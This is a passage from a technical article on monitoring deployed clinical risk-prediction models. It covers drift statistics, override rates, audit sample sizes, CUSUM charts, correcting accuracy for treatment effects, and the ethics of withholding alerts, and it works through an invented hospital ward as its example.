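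The Mayo dashboard monitored the model's predicted probabilities, not its accuracy. The team had planned to record which patients went on to receive palliative care, but other work took priority. Feedback could also have affected that measure, because the palliative care staff who decide which patients to see have access to the scores.

A slow trend is easy to miss on a dashboard like this. Over the period of use, the average prediction rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues describe as functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise would be about 3.7 points over two years, which may not be small for a model whose predictions mostly lie near zero. A chart of the last two weeks would show a rise of only 0.07 points.

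### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) summarises the change in one input as a single number. The analyst divides the input's range into bins and compares each bin's current share of patients with its share in a baseline period:

PSI = sum over all bins of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. PSI is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the patients on the invented ward have become older:

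| Age | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 60 to 79 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no important change and one above 0.25 as a major change. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2026) proposes 0.25 as a fixed trigger, but nobody has yet piloted the framework. The rule of thumb finds no important change on the invented ward, even though the share of patients aged 80 and over has risen by half.

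The cut-offs also ignore the number of patients. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly

(number of bins − 1) × (1/current patients + 1/baseline patients)

With ten bins and a baseline of 10,000 patients, a small unit that sees 50 patients a week would have an average PSI of 0.18 from chance alone, and its PSI would exceed 0.25 in roughly one week out of five. With 10,000 current patients, the average from chance falls to 0.002, so a real shift could raise the PSI to nearly 50 times that level and still leave it below 0.1.

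Statistical tests have the opposite weakness. With 80,000 predictions a day, a test can find a significant difference that is far too small to matter. A more sensible limit is one that PSI rarely exceeded in past periods of the same length when nothing went wrong. The limit can be stricter for inputs that strongly affect the score. Missing values need their own bin, or a problem like the troponin code may not show up.

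Even a well-chosen limit will not detect labels that clinicians have copied from the model's output. Confirming false alerts changes the labels but not the inputs. The model's score distribution may shift later, but only after a new version has learned from those labels.

### What alert volume can reveal

If the false positive rate on the invented ward rises from 20% to 25%, false alerts increase from 1,800 to 2,250 a year, and total alerts from 2,600 to 3,050. A standard test would probably detect the increase in total alerts within about 770 stays, or four weeks, without anyone reviewing a chart. But the count alone can't show that the model got worse, because the ward would also have 3,050 alerts a year if the model were unchanged and the number of patients who would deteriorate rose from 1,000 to 1,750.

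A well-known case of ordinary drift shows that the count can still be useful. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rezk, 2024) describes what appears to be the same case at an unnamed hospital, which shut the service down after the alert rate more than doubled compared with the period before the pandemic. The cause was a change in the patients rather than a feedback loop, but staff could see the rise in alerts without knowing which patients had sepsis.

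Rezk's own study shows that alerts can increase without a pandemic or a fall in AUC. It covers models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals. The study was a replay, in which the team trained the models on older records and then ran them on later years. At the community hospital, the results changed as follows:

| Condition | Patients with the condition, 2018 → 2021 | AUC, 2018 → 2021 | Stays with an alert, 2018 → 2021 |
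|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 14.6% → 17.6% | 0.905 → 0.907 | 22.4% → 26.6% |
| Delirium | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.976 → 0.962 | 10.8% → 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 1.7% → 1.7% | 0.963 → 0.956 | 11.9% → 17.2% |

The share of stays with a sepsis alert rose by 45% from 2018 to 2021, although sepsis was equally common in both years. At most 10% of those alerts could have been correct in 2021, down from 14%. The increase began before the pandemic. Rezk links it to patients' records, which contained more observations each year. Larger records cannot be the whole explanation, because records also grew at the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, where alert rates stayed flat. A limit on alert volume that suits one hospital may therefore be wrong for another.

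Alert volume can stay steady even when the alerts are poor. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model at a large academic centre found that the model alerted on 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. If the alert rate had stayed at 18%, a chart of alert volume would have looked stable despite the missed cases.

### What a falling override rate can mean

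The override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or decline to follow. A fall looks like good news, but it has several possible causes. Suppose clinicians on the invented ward accept every correct alert and override 80% of the false ones, for an override rate of 55%. The rate could then fall to 40% in at least three ways:

| | Alerts | False alerts | Overridden | Override rate | False alerts accepted |
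|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,600 | 1,800 | 1,440 | 55% | 360 |
| The model improves | 1,600 | 800 | 640 | 40% | 160 |
| Clinicians become less critical | 2,600 | 1,800 | 1,040 | 40% | 760 |
| Twice as many patients deteriorate | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 40% | 320 |

If only one of these changes happens, alert volume helps to identify it, because the volume falls in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises in the third, but on a real ward the changes may happen together. The second case matters most for retraining because it doubles the number of false alerts that clinicians accept, and these can become false labels. To confirm that this is happening, the hospital needs someone to review a sample of accepted alerts without seeing the clinician's response.

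Published figures give little guidance on what override rate is normal. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) reviewed 50 studies and found override rates in only four, ranging from 12% to 38%. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reported that clinicians accepted 57% of the alerts from a machine-learning system that checks prescriptions. It cites override rates of 46% to 96% for older systems based on fixed rules. These differences may reflect the task and the design of the alerts as much as their accuracy.

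Overrides also depend on how tired clinicians are of alerts. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, nurses at one centre who reported more alert fatigue also reported a stronger intention to override. The association was modest, and fewer than one in five of the nurses had received structured exposure to the tools, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would do on a ward with a mature system.

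An average override rate can hide differences in how clinicians respond to alerts. A senior specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may be seeing the same mistakes. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends separating override rates by specialty, ward, seniority and role. It also recommends tracking the time from alert to action and the share of alerts that lead to action.

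*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring programme in use at Stanford Health Care. It divides monitoring into system integrity (whether the software runs), performance (whether it stays accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits patients and clinicians). For each measure, a monitoring plan specifies when someone reviews it, who must act on a change and what they should do. The abstract gives no override figures. According to a vendor's blog post, Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, Stanford tracks acceptance and overrides for a tool that discourages low-value laboratory tests. The post also says that Stanford adjusts or retires a tool that screens inpatients for hospice care if "Not relevant" responses exceed a threshold, but the post does not give the threshold.

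*SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) describes what is probably the same laboratory tool, which predicts when a repeat test would give a stable result. The hospital can check a prediction only when a clinician overrides the alert and the test goes ahead, because accepting the alert means cancelling the test. The override rate therefore also determines how much evidence the hospital has about the tool's accuracy, and most of that evidence is lost if overrides become rare.

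### Error rates and the need for a reference set

Accuracy measures can mislead even when the labels are correct. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, describes a model for predicting readmission after heart failure. The model's AUC passed the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. The oversight committee discovered this only when it asked how often a flag was correct. A dashboard should therefore show calibration, along with the positive predictive value and false positive rate at the alert threshold in use.

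If the labels come from exposed records, these measures also move for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. The two feedback loops push apparent accuracy in opposite directions:

| What happens on the invented ward | Recorded events | Apparent positive predictive value | False positive rate found by blinded review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1,000 | 31% | 20% |
| Staff prevent 25% of the events the model predicts | 800 | 23% | 22% |
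| Clinicians confirm half of the false alerts | 1,900 | 65% | 20% |
| A new version halves the false alerts | 1,000 | 47% | 10% |

The hospital's own figures make the model look worse when treatment works and better when clinicians copy its mistakes. These effects can cancel out, as in the earlier example with 400 wrong labels. Once the hospital retrains the model and resets its threshold, the copied labels in the third row can also raise the actual false positive rate to 28%, as calculated earlier.

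The hospital needs a reference set of cases that reviewers have labelled independently of the model and that developers keep out of training. Its labels do not change with clinicians' clicks, so the hospital can compare every version of the model by the same standard. But a fixed set gradually stops resembling the ward's current patients, so the hospital also has to review a fresh random sample at regular intervals to measure the live false positive rate.

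Even a blinded review cannot count the events that treatment prevented, which is why the second row shows 22%. The hospital needs other methods to measure the effect of treatment.

Changes in coding can also affect calibration. In Rezk's study, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one or both hospitals, but not for acute kidney injury. The sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes entered at discharge, while the kidney labels came from laboratory criteria. Rezk suspects this explains the difference, since coding habits change more easily than laboratory criteria, but the study did not test it.

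In a May 2026 policy brief on radiology, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) proposed a way to get an earlier signal. Its Ensemble Monitoring Model estimates how uncertain a tool's prediction is for each scan, such as whether the scan shows a brain bleed. This gives doctors a warning before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. The check could still miss an error caused by a feedback loop if the monitoring models had learned from the same faulty labels as the tool.

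### How many stays to review

The size of the random sample depends on the smallest change the hospital wants to detect. Let p₀ be the expected false positive rate and p₁ the higher rate that should trigger a response. The number of patients without the event that the sample needs is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The value 1.96 sets a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of audits when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the test's power). Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% needs about 528 patients without the event. One in ten stays on the invented ward has the event, so the hospital would have to review about 587 randomly drawn stays.

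Other questions need very different numbers:

| What the hospital wants to detect | Random stays to review |
|---|---|
| False positive rate rises from 20% to 28% | about 235 |
| False positive rate rises from 20% to 25% | about 587 |
| The same rise, compared with an earlier audit of equal size | about 1,216 in each audit |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 75% | about 5,280 |
| False positive rate rises from 20% to 25% in a subgroup with 10% of patients | about 5,870 |

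The third row is larger because the earlier audit's estimate is uncertain, whereas the formula treats the 20% as known. The fourth is larger because only patients with the event count towards sensitivity, and they are rare. For the last row, drawing extra stays from the subgroup until it has 587 would take less work.

The ward's experts in the previous section could review 400 stays per cycle. If they drew all 400 at random, they would have about a 65% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. Combining two cycles would give a more reliable answer but delay detection.

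Small subgroups also make fixed triggers unreliable. Nemteanu and colleagues propose a response when accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%. If the ward reviews 587 stays, a subgroup with 10% of patients will have about 59. Even if the model is equally accurate for everyone, chance would produce a gap of more than ten percentage points in about 7% of audits. With several subgroups, false alarms would become common.

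Detecting a change in patient outcomes takes even more data. Suppose alerts had reduced the share of stays with deterioration from 10% to 8%, and a retrained model lost half of that benefit. The share would rise to 9%, and the ward would need about 6,000 stays, or more than seven months, to detect the change reliably. An outbreak or a staff shortage could cause the same increase, so an outcome chart is a poor early warning of feedback-loop drift.

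### False alarms, staff time and who reads the dashboard

A dashboard can itself cause alert fatigue. The Mayo platform marks an input red when its distribution differs from the training data at the 5% level. With 126 inputs, about six would be red by chance even if nothing had changed. A weekly check at the same level has a 93% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals should treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, with one test for changes in the data and another for loss of performance. Hospitals would then at least have to decide in advance how many false alarms they can tolerate.

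Gourishankar and Shalhout (2026), in *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease*, suggest specifying two or three conditions that automatically prompt a review, such as a sustained decline in calibration. For feedback-loop drift, the invented ward could base its conditions on the false positive rate in the blinded sample, the alert volume, and unexplained rises in recorded events. The first would justify stopping a retraining, and the other two reviewing more charts.

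The most informative layer also takes by far the most staff time. At Mayo, two staff checks a week, at five to ten minutes each, take between 9 and 17 hours a year. An audit of 587 stays takes about 290 hours if two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every chart. This difference probably helps explain why hospitals watch inputs and predictions more closely than errors. IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, since no ready-made tool yet covers performance, subgroups and drift. In an interview for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a senior informatics officer recalled that their centre had monitored nothing five years earlier and had first aimed for one check a year.

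There is also little evidence about which dashboards work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) finds that evidence for the effectiveness of many monitoring approaches is still weak. It calls for studies that measure how long detection takes, how many warnings are correct and how much human effort they need.

The people who read the dashboard need to understand both the statistics and the ward. At the Mayo Clinic, four data scientists took turns reading it, each for a month. The person who had built the model did not take a turn, because their job was to retrain it when necessary. The team found that one member might dismiss a 5% shift in an input that another wanted to act on at once, so they emailed each other about every shift and decided together. IHI describes organisations that assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. This makes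 sense for feedback-loop drift, because a data scientist may notice that overrides have fallen but need a clinician to explain that staff on the ward have stopped checking patients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that senior clinicians and safety teams review such patterns weekly or monthly, and after an incident or a software update.

Ward staff need a much simpler message. The Mayo team used four colours: blue for normal operation, green for a minor change in layout, yellow for scores that might be less reliable, for example because they were a day old, and red when staff should not use the tool. Feedback-loop drift could leave this display blue, because the software is running and every input is present. A hospital using this scheme should therefore switch to yellow when a blinded audit finds too many false alerts, and tell staff to examine the patient before confirming an alert.

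## Measuring accuracy when alerts change outcomes

A chart reviewer can tell whether a ward patient deteriorated, but not whether she would have deteriorated without the antibiotics that followed her alert. The model's accuracy depends on what would have happened without treatment, which a hospital can only estimate from patients whose care the alert did not change or from assumptions about the treatment's effect.

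### Which outcome to compare with the prediction

Suppose 100 patients have the same vital signs, and treatment halves their risk of deterioration.

| Care the 100 patients receive | Number who deteriorate |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets treatment | 40 |
| Usual care without the model: doctors treat half of them on their own judgment | 30 |
| Care with the model: doctors treat everyone after an alert | 20 |

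The hospital recorded 20 deteriorations, but it should compare the prediction with 30, the number that would have occurred under usual care without the alert. This is because an alert is useful if it warns staff about danger they would otherwise have missed. In the invented ward, the 1,000 patients who would deteriorate "without extra care" are likewise those who would deteriorate under usual care without the alert.

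Researchers differ on which risk a model should predict. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the US Food and Drug Administration, study models that predict what happens if a patient gets standard care and no additional treatment (*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*). Ansari and colleagues target the outcome without the model, which includes the effect of any treatment doctors would have given anyway. The two targets agree if the alert introduces a treatment that nobody used before. They can differ for antibiotics, which doctors already prescribe. In the example, the risk is 40% under the first target and 30% under the second, so a model that predicts 30% is ten points too low for the first and well calibrated for the second. A monitoring plan should therefore specify which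 target it uses.

Feng and colleagues' main example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. They did not monitor TREWS themselves, but they cite studies that link it to fewer deaths in hospital and earlier antibiotic orders. Clinicians' willingness to engage with its alerts depended on their previous experience of them, so the model's influence on outcomes probably changes over time.

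There are at least seven ways to estimate the missing outcome:

| Measurement | Assumption it needs | What breaks it | Cost to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients only | At the same predicted risk, untreated patients resemble treated ones | Doctors treat the patients who look worst | None directly |
| Weighting the untreated patients | The record explains who got treatment, and some patients of every kind go untreated | Unrecorded bedside impressions, or alerts that always lead to treatment | None directly |
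| Modelling the treatment | The estimate of the treatment's effect is correct | Unrecorded reasons for treating | None directly |
| Surrogate outcome | The substitute follows the real outcome, and the alert does not change it | Treatment that changes both | None, unless it requires an extra test |
| Shadow run | Patients and care remain as they were during the run | Later drift | A delay before anyone benefits from alerts |
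| Holdout group | Staff treat held-out patients as they would if the model did not exist | Staff who have learned from the alerts or come to depend on them | Held-out patients lose the benefit of the model |
| Randomly withheld alerts | Staff do not take the absence of an alert as reassurance | Less attention to patients without alerts | Patients lose the alert and perhaps some ordinary attention |

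### Why untreated patients can mislead, and when they do not

In the next example, a model predicts a 50% risk for 100 patients and a 10% risk for another 100. Both predictions would be correct if no patients were treated, but doctors treat most of the high-risk group.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Untreated | Events among the untreated | Events if nobody got treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
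| 10% | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 19 | 60 |

Among the untreated patients, 17% (19 of 110) have the event, but the rate would be 30% if nobody were treated. Inverse-probability weighting, used earlier to choose cases to label, corrects this underestimate. Each untreated patient counts 5 times in the high-risk group and 1.11 times in the low-risk group, which gives 60 events among 200 patients, or 30%.

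Feng and colleagues doubt that weights would work well in live monitoring. A hospital has to estimate each patient's chance of treatment, and that chance changes as clinicians gain or lose trust in the model. A better model also makes the weights more extreme, because clinicians leave fewer high-risk patients untreated.

Their alternative is to check calibration separately at each level of predicted risk, which needs no weights. In the table, 10 of 20 untreated high-risk patients and 9 of 90 untreated low-risk patients have the event, both as predicted. If doctors start treating more of the high-risk group, fewer untreated patients remain to check, but the expected rate among them stays at 50%. The error rate and the AUC can shift because they depend on the mix of risks among untreated patients.

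This works under either of two conditions. The first is *conditional exchangeability*, which requires that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It fails if a doctor sees two patients with a 50% score and treats only the one who is grey and sweating. The untreated patients with that score might then have an event rate of only 30%. If the record contains what the doctor saw, the hospital can restore the condition by comparing patients who also share those findings.

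The other condition, *time-constant selection bias*, allows such a gap if it stays the same size. Suppose the true risk in the group rises from 50% to 60%, and the rate among untreated patients rises from 30% to 40%. The hospital still underestimates the risk by 20 points, but it correctly detects the ten-point rise. If doctors also became better at choosing the sickest patients to treat, the gap could widen to 30 points. The untreated rate would then stay at 30%, and the hospital would miss the rise.

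### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations from a target so that a lasting change stands out from chance variation. Suppose the invented ward wants at least 30% of its alerts to be correct. After each alert, the program calculates

new total = max(0, old total + 0.30 − y)

where y is 1 for a correct alert and 0 for a false one. A false alert therefore adds 0.30 and a correct one subtracts 0.70, but the total never falls below zero.

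| Alert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | False | False | Correct | False | False | False | Correct | False |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

While positive predictive value stays at 30%, the steps cancel out on average. If it falls to 20%, the total rises by an average of 0.10 per alert. The chart gives an alarm when the total passes a control limit. At the ward's 2,600 alerts a year, a limit of about 46 keeps the annual chance of a false alarm to roughly 10%. If positive predictive value fell to 20% when the total was zero, the total would reach that limit after about 460 alerts, or nine weeks.

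The chart's accuracy depends on its labels. If staff prevent a quarter of the events that the model correctly predicts, apparent positive predictive value falls to 23%, and the chart's total passes the limit in about 13 weeks even though the model has not changed.

Feng and colleagues' version of the chart compares each outcome with the probability expected for that patient. In its simplest form, based on logistic regression, the charted value at patient t is

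C(t) = the largest value, over every possible starting patient s, of ‖(yₛ − pₛ)zₛ + … + (yₜ − pₜ)zₜ‖

The outcome is y (1 or 0), and p is its expected probability if nothing has changed. The list z holds the quantities the chart follows, such as a constant and the model's prediction, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Including the constant helps the chart detect a general rise or fall in risk, and including the prediction helps it detect a change concentrated in high-risk or low-risk patients. The chart tries every patient as the starting point because nobody knows when the change began. It is called "score-based" because statisticians call (y − p)z a score, which is unrelated to the patient's risk score.

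The program recalculates the control limit with each new patient. It simulates many sets of outcomes for the patients who actually arrived, assuming nothing has changed, and sets the limit so that only a planned share of those simulations would give an alarm. A change in the mix of untreated patients therefore should not cause a false alarm by itself. The method needs an initial period without drift to learn from, and false alarms exceed the planned rate if that period is too short.

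### Over-trust, retraining and a test on nausea after surgery

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the same study, describes simulations with three levels of clinician trust in the algorithm. When clinicians had no trust in it, treatment was unrelated to the prediction. When their trust was calibrated, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. When they over-trusted it, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below that.

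When risk changed at both ends of the scale, trust had little effect on how quickly the chart detected the change. When risk changed mostly in high-risk patients, over-trust delayed detection substantially because few of those patients remained untreated. A ward deterioration alert is prone to this delay because successful treatment distorts the labels of high-risk patients first. Ansari and colleagues object that the method therefore weakens as trust grows, just when treatment most distorts the measured accuracy. They add that the chart can show that performance changed but not by how much.

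Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large simulated shift, the median alarm came 80 patients later with retraining than without. After a smaller shift, retraining often repaired the calibration before there was enough evidence to trigger the chart's alarm, and fewer than half of the runs gave one. Feng and colleagues see this as a race between updating and monitoring. Their simulated updates learned only from patients on standard care, so the result is weak evidence about a hospital that retrains on all its exposed records.

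Feng and colleagues also tested the chart on 2,434 surgical patients at UCSF, using a random forest that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as having additional treatment, and used the chart to monitor the rest. The chart began rising in May 2020 and gave an alarm late that year. They suggest several possible causes, including new prescribing habits in the anaesthesia department and a different mix of patients during the pandemic.

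In a second test, the team retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for training and 60% for monitoring. The AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63, and the chart detected no change in calibration. This is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem, because monitoring of the retrained model did not start until October 2020, so its baseline already included months after the apparent shift. In both tests, the team replayed old records and assumed conditional exchangeability. No clinician acted on the model's predictions, so the study did not test the chart on a live feedback loop.

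### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compare several monitoring targets for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. The hospital could check three things:

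- whether average positive and negative predictive values stay above agreed limits;
- whether they stay above such limits in each of several chosen subgroups;
- whether predictions are too extreme in any subgroup.

The check for extreme predictions keeps a running total. With a tolerance of 0.02, a patient with a 70% predicted risk of readmission adds 0.68 to the total if they avoid readmission and subtracts 0.32 if they return. If 70% of such patients return, the average change is −0.02, so the total tends not to rise. If only half return, it rises by an average of 0.18 per patient.

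The preprint *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) compares monitoring methods in 12 simulated scenarios. A naive chart, which ignored the effect of treatment, gave the fastest alarm when performance fell for everyone, partly because measured positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went live. In other scenarios, it was among the slowest. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful, especially for small changes. Its main weakness is that an alarm may be caused by a small subgroup for whom the model was badly calibrated from the start.

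Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with a follow-up appointment, because more patients received one, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without an appointment. For this example, Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to check for extreme predictions using ordinary records. This check still relies on conditional exchangeability, which the hospital cannot verify from those records.

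### Correcting for the effect of treatment

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the model prevented and use that number to correct the accuracy measures. If E is the change in the overall event rate caused by the model, then

corrected positive predictive value = observed positive predictive value − E ÷ (share of stays with an alert)

corrected sensitivity = 1 − (share of stays with an event but no alert) ÷ (observed event rate − E)

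With an effective intervention rate of 25%, the event rate in the invented ward falls from 10% to 8%, so E is −0.02. Corrected positive predictive value is 0.23 + (0.02 ÷ 0.26), or 31%. Corrected sensitivity is 1 − (0.02 ÷ 0.10), or 80%. Both match the values that would be seen if alerts led to no extra care.

The hospital has to estimate E. It multiplies the effect of treatment among treated patients by the share of patients treated, both before and after launch, and takes the difference. Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, and the share of patients treated rises from 10% to 18%. The model then lowers the event rate by 0.25 × 0.08, or two percentage points. If the analyst wrongly estimates the effect of treatment at 15 points, the corrected positive predictive value is 28% instead of 31%.

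The error is small here because the alerts added few treatments relative to the number of alerts. Ansari and colleagues point out that the error would almost disappear for a resource such as a full intensive care unit, where a model changes who gets a bed but not how many people do.

In their simulation of one million patients, the corrected measures closely followed the true ones. However, the simulated doctors ignored information that only they could see, so the simulation did not test the assumption most likely to fail on a real ward. The method also requires one prediction per patient or stay, but the invented ward recalculates risk every hour, so the hospital would first have to reduce each stay to a single alert decision.

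### Surrogate outcomes and shadow runs

A surrogate outcome is an earlier or more easily measured substitute for the outcome the model predicts. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival at five days, as an early warning of trouble. This shortens the wait but does not remove the effect of treatment, since antibiotics can also change survival at five days. A blood sample taken when the alert fires, before treatment, would avoid that effect, but the hospital would also need to sample some patients without alerts.

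Hospitals can also monitor patients' outcomes directly. The scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* notes that this may be preferable when the labels are unreliable. But outcomes reflect the combined effect of the model, the staff and the treatment. Ansari and colleagues warn that a lack of improvement may mean that clinicians ignore an accurate model or have no effective treatment to offer.

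A shadow run before launch measures outcomes under usual care without taking alerts away from anyone. Once the ward has live alerts, a shadow run of a new version can't measure outcomes under usual care, because the old version's alerts still influence patients' treatment.

### What withholding alerts costs the invented ward

Random withholding needs the fewest assumptions. If the ward withholds alerts for a random 5% of stays, it gets 500 stays and about 50 events under usual care. The model still calculates scores in the background and should flag about 40 of those 50 patients. That gives a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Alerts would have prevented 10 of the 50 events at an effective intervention rate of 25%, or 4 at the 10% estimated in Toronto.

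The ward can get a more precise estimate without adding risk to patients. About 130 of the silenced stays would have triggered an alert, and 31% of those patients deteriorate. Applying this rate to all 2,600 stays above the threshold gives about 800 events. The 7,400 stays below the threshold contain another 200, which the alerts did not affect. The estimated sensitivity is again 800 of 1,000, or 80%, but the margin of error falls to about 5 percentage points.

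| Share of stays silenced | Events in silenced stays | Margin from silenced stays alone | Margin using all stays below the threshold | Events that alerts would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 25 points | 10 points | 2 |
| 5% | 50 | 11 points | 5 points | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 8 points | 4 points | 20 |
| 25% | 250 | 5 points | 3 points | 50 |

The smaller margins are valid only if staff do not assume that a patient without an alert is safe. If they do, a patient whose alert the program secretly withholds may also be worse off than under usual care. Telling staff which stays have alerts withheld avoids this false reassurance, but they may then watch those patients more closely than usual.

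The ward can also use the silenced stays to estimate how much the alerts help. Patients above the threshold deteriorate in 31% of cases without an alert and 23% with one. After a year, the margin of error on this 8-point difference is also about 8 points, so the ward would need more than one year of data to be confident of a benefit.

Detection would be slow too. The scoping review lists as an open question how many patients a hospital must misclassify before it can detect a fall in performance. If the hospital withheld alerts for 5% of stays, only two or three withheld alerts a week would enter the CUSUM chart. A fall in positive predictive value from 30% to 20% would then take about 41 weeks to detect, instead of nine if every label were reliable. Over those 41 weeks, the model would produce about 200 extra false alerts.

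### How large a holdout group should be for retraining

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the model's scores from a random group of patients and training the next version on that group alone. The group may need to be larger than one used only to check the model. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group, because clinicians had a reason for not treating them.

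If n is the size of the holdout group, the total cost is

cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where N is the number of held-out patients plus those who will later receive the new score. The cost per patient without a score is k₁, and k₂(n) is the cost per patient with a score trained on n people. A larger group improves the model but leaves more people without its help. If extra training data bring diminishing returns, one size minimises the total.

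For the ward, the best size for the held-out group is the one that leads to the fewest deteriorations. Suppose the deterioration rate is 10% without alerts and 8% with alerts from a perfect new version, and that a version trained on n held-out stays gives a rate of 8% plus 5/n. Training on 500 stays would then give a rate of 9%. With 10,000 stays in total, the best size is about 1,600, or 16% of stays. A group of that size leads to about 58 more deteriorations than using a perfect model for everyone, compared with about 105 for a group of 500. If ten hospitals pooled their data, the best size would be about 5,000 of 100,000 stays, or 5%. The 5/n term is invented, so a hospital would have to replace it with a learning curve from its own data.

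Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove more generally that, with a well-chosen holdout size and update frequency, the total cost grows in proportion to N^(2/3), so ten times as many patients bring less than five times the cost. If developers never update the model, or retrain it on exposed records, the cost grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that the disease drifts gradually and that a more accurate score always helps more. It also assumes that a doctor sees a patient once, treats her and later learns the outcome, which is simpler than a ward with hourly scores.

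Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout group would not have a score calculated at their first scan, and their doctors would decide whether to prescribe aspirin using the best practice available without it. Doctors who have used the score for years might still apply what they learned from it to these women. Assigning some doctors only to held-out patients would reduce this problem, but those doctors would keep any knowledge they had already gained from the score.

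### Whether a hospital may withhold alerts

In a 2025 article, *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*, Ansari and colleagues described how treatment hides a model's true accuracy. In the 2026 preprint, they compare random withholding to a randomised trial that never ends. They argue that once clinicians rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the attention they receive.

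Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to withhold scores also harms patients. A holdout group confines the harm from poor prediction to a limited number of people, whereas the alternatives leave everyone with a less accurate score. In the invented ward, silencing alerts for 5% of stays leads to 10 more events a year. A bad retraining that halved the alerts' benefit would lead to 100 more. Withholding could therefore be worthwhile even if such a failure were fairly unlikely, but only if the ward noticed it in time. At the detection speed calculated above, most of the gain would come after the first year.

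This calculation does not answer the fairness objection, because the patients who lose an alert are not the ones who later benefit from a better model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that their method does not apply where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. They find it easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where existing care usually finds the problem and a miss is rarely dangerous. Feng and colleagues also mention randomly withholding recommendations, where ethical, when clinicians treat almost every high-risk patient.

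The case for withholding a ward alert is strongest while the alert's benefit is still uncertain. An ethics committee could approve withholding for a fixed period, with a rule for stopping early, and staff could still call for help on their own judgment. The ward might withhold only alerts just above the threshold, where missing an alert puts each patient at less risk, but it would then learn nothing about the highest-risk patients, whose labels may be the most distorted by treatment. If a trial has already shown that the alerts save lives, the ward should rely on the other methods and accept less certain estimates.

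## Retraining, testing and releasing an update

Hospitals often respond to a drift alarm by retraining the model on recent records. If the model's alerts influenced those records, retraining can build the resulting errors into the next version. It is safer to find the cause first, choose the smallest change that addresses it, decide which records the new version may learn from, and test that version against the old one before and after release.

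### Finding the cause

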